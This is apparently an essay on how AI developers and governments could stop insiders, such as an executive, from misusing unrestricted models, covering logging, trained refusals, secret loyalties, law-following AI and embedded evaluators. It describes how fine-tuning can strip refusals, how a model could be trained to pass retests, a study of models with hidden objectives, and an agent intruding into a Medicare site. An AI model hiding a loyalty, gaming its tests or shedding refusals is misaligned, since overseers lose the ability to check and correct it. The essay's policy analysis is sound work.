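OpenAI's experience suggests that monitoring can catch a model misbehaving, but it is weak evidence that monitoring would restrain an executive. Logs are also useful only once someone reads them. An agent broke into the Medicare website in June, and OpenAI's security team apparently didn't find out until August.

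Even a quick review may come too late. Forethought notes that checking logs afterwards helps mainly when a wrongdoer needs many answers from the model. Someone plotting a coup for months might need thousands, but the executive could get her neighbour's file within hours, using only a few. The reviewers could still discipline her and destroy the file, and the risk of being caught might deter her. They would need to know what her job is as well as what she asked, because a member of the security team may have a good reason to look into someone who has threatened the staff.

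Logging has drawbacks too. Forethought warns that a court could order a company to hand over its logs as evidence against it, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to want fewer of them. A central record of everything the researchers typed would be an attractive target for spies, and employees can reasonably object to their manager browsing their conversations. A company could limit these harms by deleting old logs on a fixed schedule and requiring a recorded reason to open anyone's file. But the chief executive shouldn't set that schedule or choose the reviewers alone, since she could then delete records that embarrassed her.

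### Models that refuse their own developer

A model can stop the executive before she has the file by refusing to help her. Forethought recommends training models to refuse to help anyone break the law, get round the developer's security, or give later models a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person. It also wants models to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would be a powerful check, but a false alarm could ruin an innocent employee, so a person should investigate each one before anyone acts on it.

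Anthropic already asks Claude to refuse Anthropic in some cases, but that doesn't stop someone with access to a helpful-only model. Forethought therefore suggests that developers avoid keeping such models. They could train one only when an evaluation needs it, and perhaps delete it afterwards so that no one could misuse it later. A developer that kept one could make staff use it through an interface that records their requests, or require several people to approve access.

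Deleting the model would make it harder to check the tester's results later, and training another would take time. *Fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts an existing model, is a more serious difficulty. Researchers do it constantly, and any round could remove refusals, intentionally or not. Forethought suggests recording all fine-tuning and automatically retesting each model afterwards, but admits that someone might train a model to pass the tests. Refusals therefore work well against an executive who has to ask an engineer for an unrestricted model, but poorly against an engineer who can make one.

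Dividing the work would make that harder for the engineer. Forethought proposes that different teams write the rules for a model, turn them into training material, and train it, with several people reviewing the code. The company would then compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store copies of it in several places, so that anyone could detect a later change. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. It could in principle prove that the model answering the executive was the one that had passed the tests, although Anthropic would decide which weights to approve.

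Testers could check whether a model's refusals apply to insiders by sending it the same forbidden request from a customer's account, from an employee's account on the internal system, and under standing instructions written in the company's name. If the model refuses the customer but helps the employee, the company has exempted its staff. Forethought would also have a team try to obtain an unrestricted model by any means an insider might use.

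Secret loyalties are hard to find just by questioning a model. In an experiment that Forethought cites, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could search the model's training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Outside testers with such limited access could miss a secret loyalty that an executive wanted to hide.

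### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed *law-following AI* in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises it as a general duty on advanced AI agents to obey the law, and to refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. One attraction of the proposal is that an executive can't rewrite the criminal law the way she can rewrite her company's list of things its AI refuses to do.

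O'Keefe and his co-authors base the idea on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It assumes that human agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law" and stay accountable for breaking it. An assistant whose boss tells him to break into a neighbour's email has a reason to refuse, because he can go to prison for it. A software agent has no fear of prison, so unless its developer trains it to refuse, it will do things for the boss that a human assistant would have been afraid to do.

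The argument for AI that refuses unlawful orders is strongest for governments, which have relied on soldiers and civil servants to refuse them. Forethought's policy proposals favour training government AI systems to follow the law, and not merely instructions. The Pentagon could hardly object in principle, since it asked Anthropic for "all lawful uses" and a law-following model would refuse only unlawful ones. But officials would probably want their own lawyers to decide what was lawful. Training a model to refuse certain tasks might even count as manipulating it, on the reading that the Washington appeals court adopted in Anthropic's case.

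Some of the difficulties concern the law itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points to actions that are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, many trading agents might learn to get round rules designed to stop people from manipulating markets. Many offences also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. And a model that followed the law perfectly could still search location data that an agency had legally bought.

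Laws can also be unjust. When Hungary let its police ban Pride marches, a strictly law-following chatbot might have refused to help the organisers of a banned march write a leaflet. It seems better to require government AI systems to follow the constitution and the statutes that limit officials, without making every citizen's chatbot enforce every law. Forethought leaves open which laws a model should follow, how it should judge whether an action is illegal, and where the requirement should apply.

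An American executive order already requires government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but law-following AI is still a proposal. Forethought thinks current methods of measuring a model's lawfulness are inadequate, so an agency would have trouble checking whether a model it bought follows the law. The president could also easily withdraw an order requiring law-following AI. Forethought suggests using the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway, to put rules for government AI into statute.

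It also proposes logging all government use of AI and classifying the logs as federal records, which officials cannot lawfully destroy at will. Software would flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. This would help the marcher whose movements an agency has searched more than a refusal rule alone would, because someone outside the agency could learn of the search even if he never did.

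### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would accept *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within a company with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, so any signatory can stop complying without breaking the law.

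Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, because Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract if it embarrassed Anthropic. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

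OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. It said the work supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the Accord may have had some effect, although Altman had made his promise earlier. The terms, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are much narrower than an employee's access:

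| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, including during internal use | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | One training run at first, although METR wanted a broader survey |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with nothing published about internal-only models |
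| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and the company limits which employees they can talk to. Thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators may well discover a deceptive model, but they would probably never learn that an executive had used a helpful-only model to investigate her neighbour.

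Checking whether the people who control AI follow rules would be easier than checking whether a model does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results are a good guide to a model's behavior outside the situations tested. Finding out whether an executive opened a restricted model on a particular day takes only an accurate access record and permission to read it.

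### Who decides what the evaluators publish?

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quoted two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

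Under its agreement with Apollo, for example, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because the conclusion is unflattering. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its report. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms suit the study of models better than the study of executives, because the best evidence that an executive had ignored a rule might be what her colleagues said.

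Those colleagues may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes Balesni's account. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but the limits on access support their view.

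### Laws, employees and attorneys general

A company can let an evaluator's contract expire, but it can't cancel an audit that a statute requires. Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent safety audit every year. A future legislature could repeal the law, but only by a public vote. The audits are about safety, though, so an auditor may have no reason to ask how executives use the company's models for their own purposes.

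The auditors need supervision too. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register could discourage auditors from being lenient with clients, though it doesn't force a company to accept an audit.

Employees will often know about a breach before any auditor does. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who exposed the lie. California and New York now require large developers to follow their published frameworks, but only for catastrophic risks. If the law also required each company to publish and follow a rule on how executives may use internal models, an engineer who saw an executive break that rule could report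 it to the attorney general. Whistleblower protection should also cover employees who speak to an approved evaluator, since California's law mainly protects reports to the authorities or within the company.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, state attorneys general obtained some of its safety commitments, which it cannot withdraw on its own. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, says these commitments cover decisions such as how to test and supervise an unreleased model, and that OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept full control in this area. The commitments did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. Whether they bind OpenAI now depends on whether the attorneys general enforce them. The California suit may not test that, since its claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition.

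### Whose consent would it take?

A determined chief executive could remove many of these safeguards. Anthropic's documents show how easily a company can revise its commitments, even for respectable reasons. Its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had reached version 3.4 by July. Semafor reported that in February the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In October it retired a roadmap goal on upholding Claude's constitution. It also disclosed that it had stopped routinely checking a sample of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. To its credit, Anthropic announced these roadmap changes publicly, but it did not need anyone's permission to make them.

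| Safeguard | Who could switch it off | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy covering staff | The company's leaders | Employees, and users if the policy is public |
| Logs of internal use | Whoever runs the logging system, unless an outsider holds a copy | The reviewers |
| Trained refusals | Anyone who can retrain or replace the model | Perhaps nobody, if it is a separate internal version |
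| Embedded evaluators | The company, subject to its contract with them | The evaluators |
| Limits in a government contract | Neither side alone, although either may refuse to renew | Both sides |
| Audits required by statute | The legislature | The public |

Forethought has two replies to the objection that a leader could remove the safeguards. First, some safeguards can't be removed without another party's agreement, and people who would lose influence can resist the removal of others. Second, many people who abuse power do so because they have the opportunity, so even a removable safeguard is useful. A leader might never have considered a coup until an unrestricted model recommended it as the best way to get what he wanted. Similarly, an executive who would use a model already on her computer to profile her neighbour might not do so if she had to ask three colleagues to build one.

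The safeguards would be much stronger in combination. Suppose a statute barred the company from keeping a permanent helpful-only model, required two people from different departments to approve each temporary one, and made the company send its access records to an outside evaluator it could not dismiss without a regulator's consent. To profile her neighbour with such a model, the executive would have to invent a test to justify it, persuade an engineer and both approvers, and hope the evaluator did not ask what the test was for. Any of them could refuse, and the law would protect those who reported her. They might all agree to help her, but she could no longer do it alone and in secret.

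Government use needs a different combination of safeguards. A contract can require both the agency and the developer to consent before anyone removes a model's limits, and Forethought recommends giving each side real bargaining power. But when Anthropic insisted on its limits, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. A contractual limit is therefore reliable only if a statute requires every supplier to include it. The agency would also have to send its logs to a court or a congressional committee, because a developer that can't see how officials use its model can't tell whether they are following the contract.

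These arrangements would weaken security somewhat, because every outsider with access is another person a spy could bribe or hack. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. The second precaution is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but skilled evaluators are scarce and it would leave fewer for each company. In the executive's case, the evaluator could do most of the job with less sensitive information: who used which model, when, for what stated purpose, and who approved it. He would need to read her requests only if something looked wrong.

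Approvals also take time. Forethought concedes that many security measures would slow researchers down, and argues that developers should look for efficient ones, partly because a leader will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that causes little delay. Anthropic has been running its work in prototype isolated environments to find out how much they would reduce productivity. Some delays would be dangerous. An engineer who needs an unrestricted model to understand an attack in progress can't wait for a committee. The company could let her start at once and require her to apply for approval within 24 hours, as the EU does for police who use live facial recognition in an emergency. If the approvers refused, she would have to stop, and the evaluator would still have a record of what she had done.
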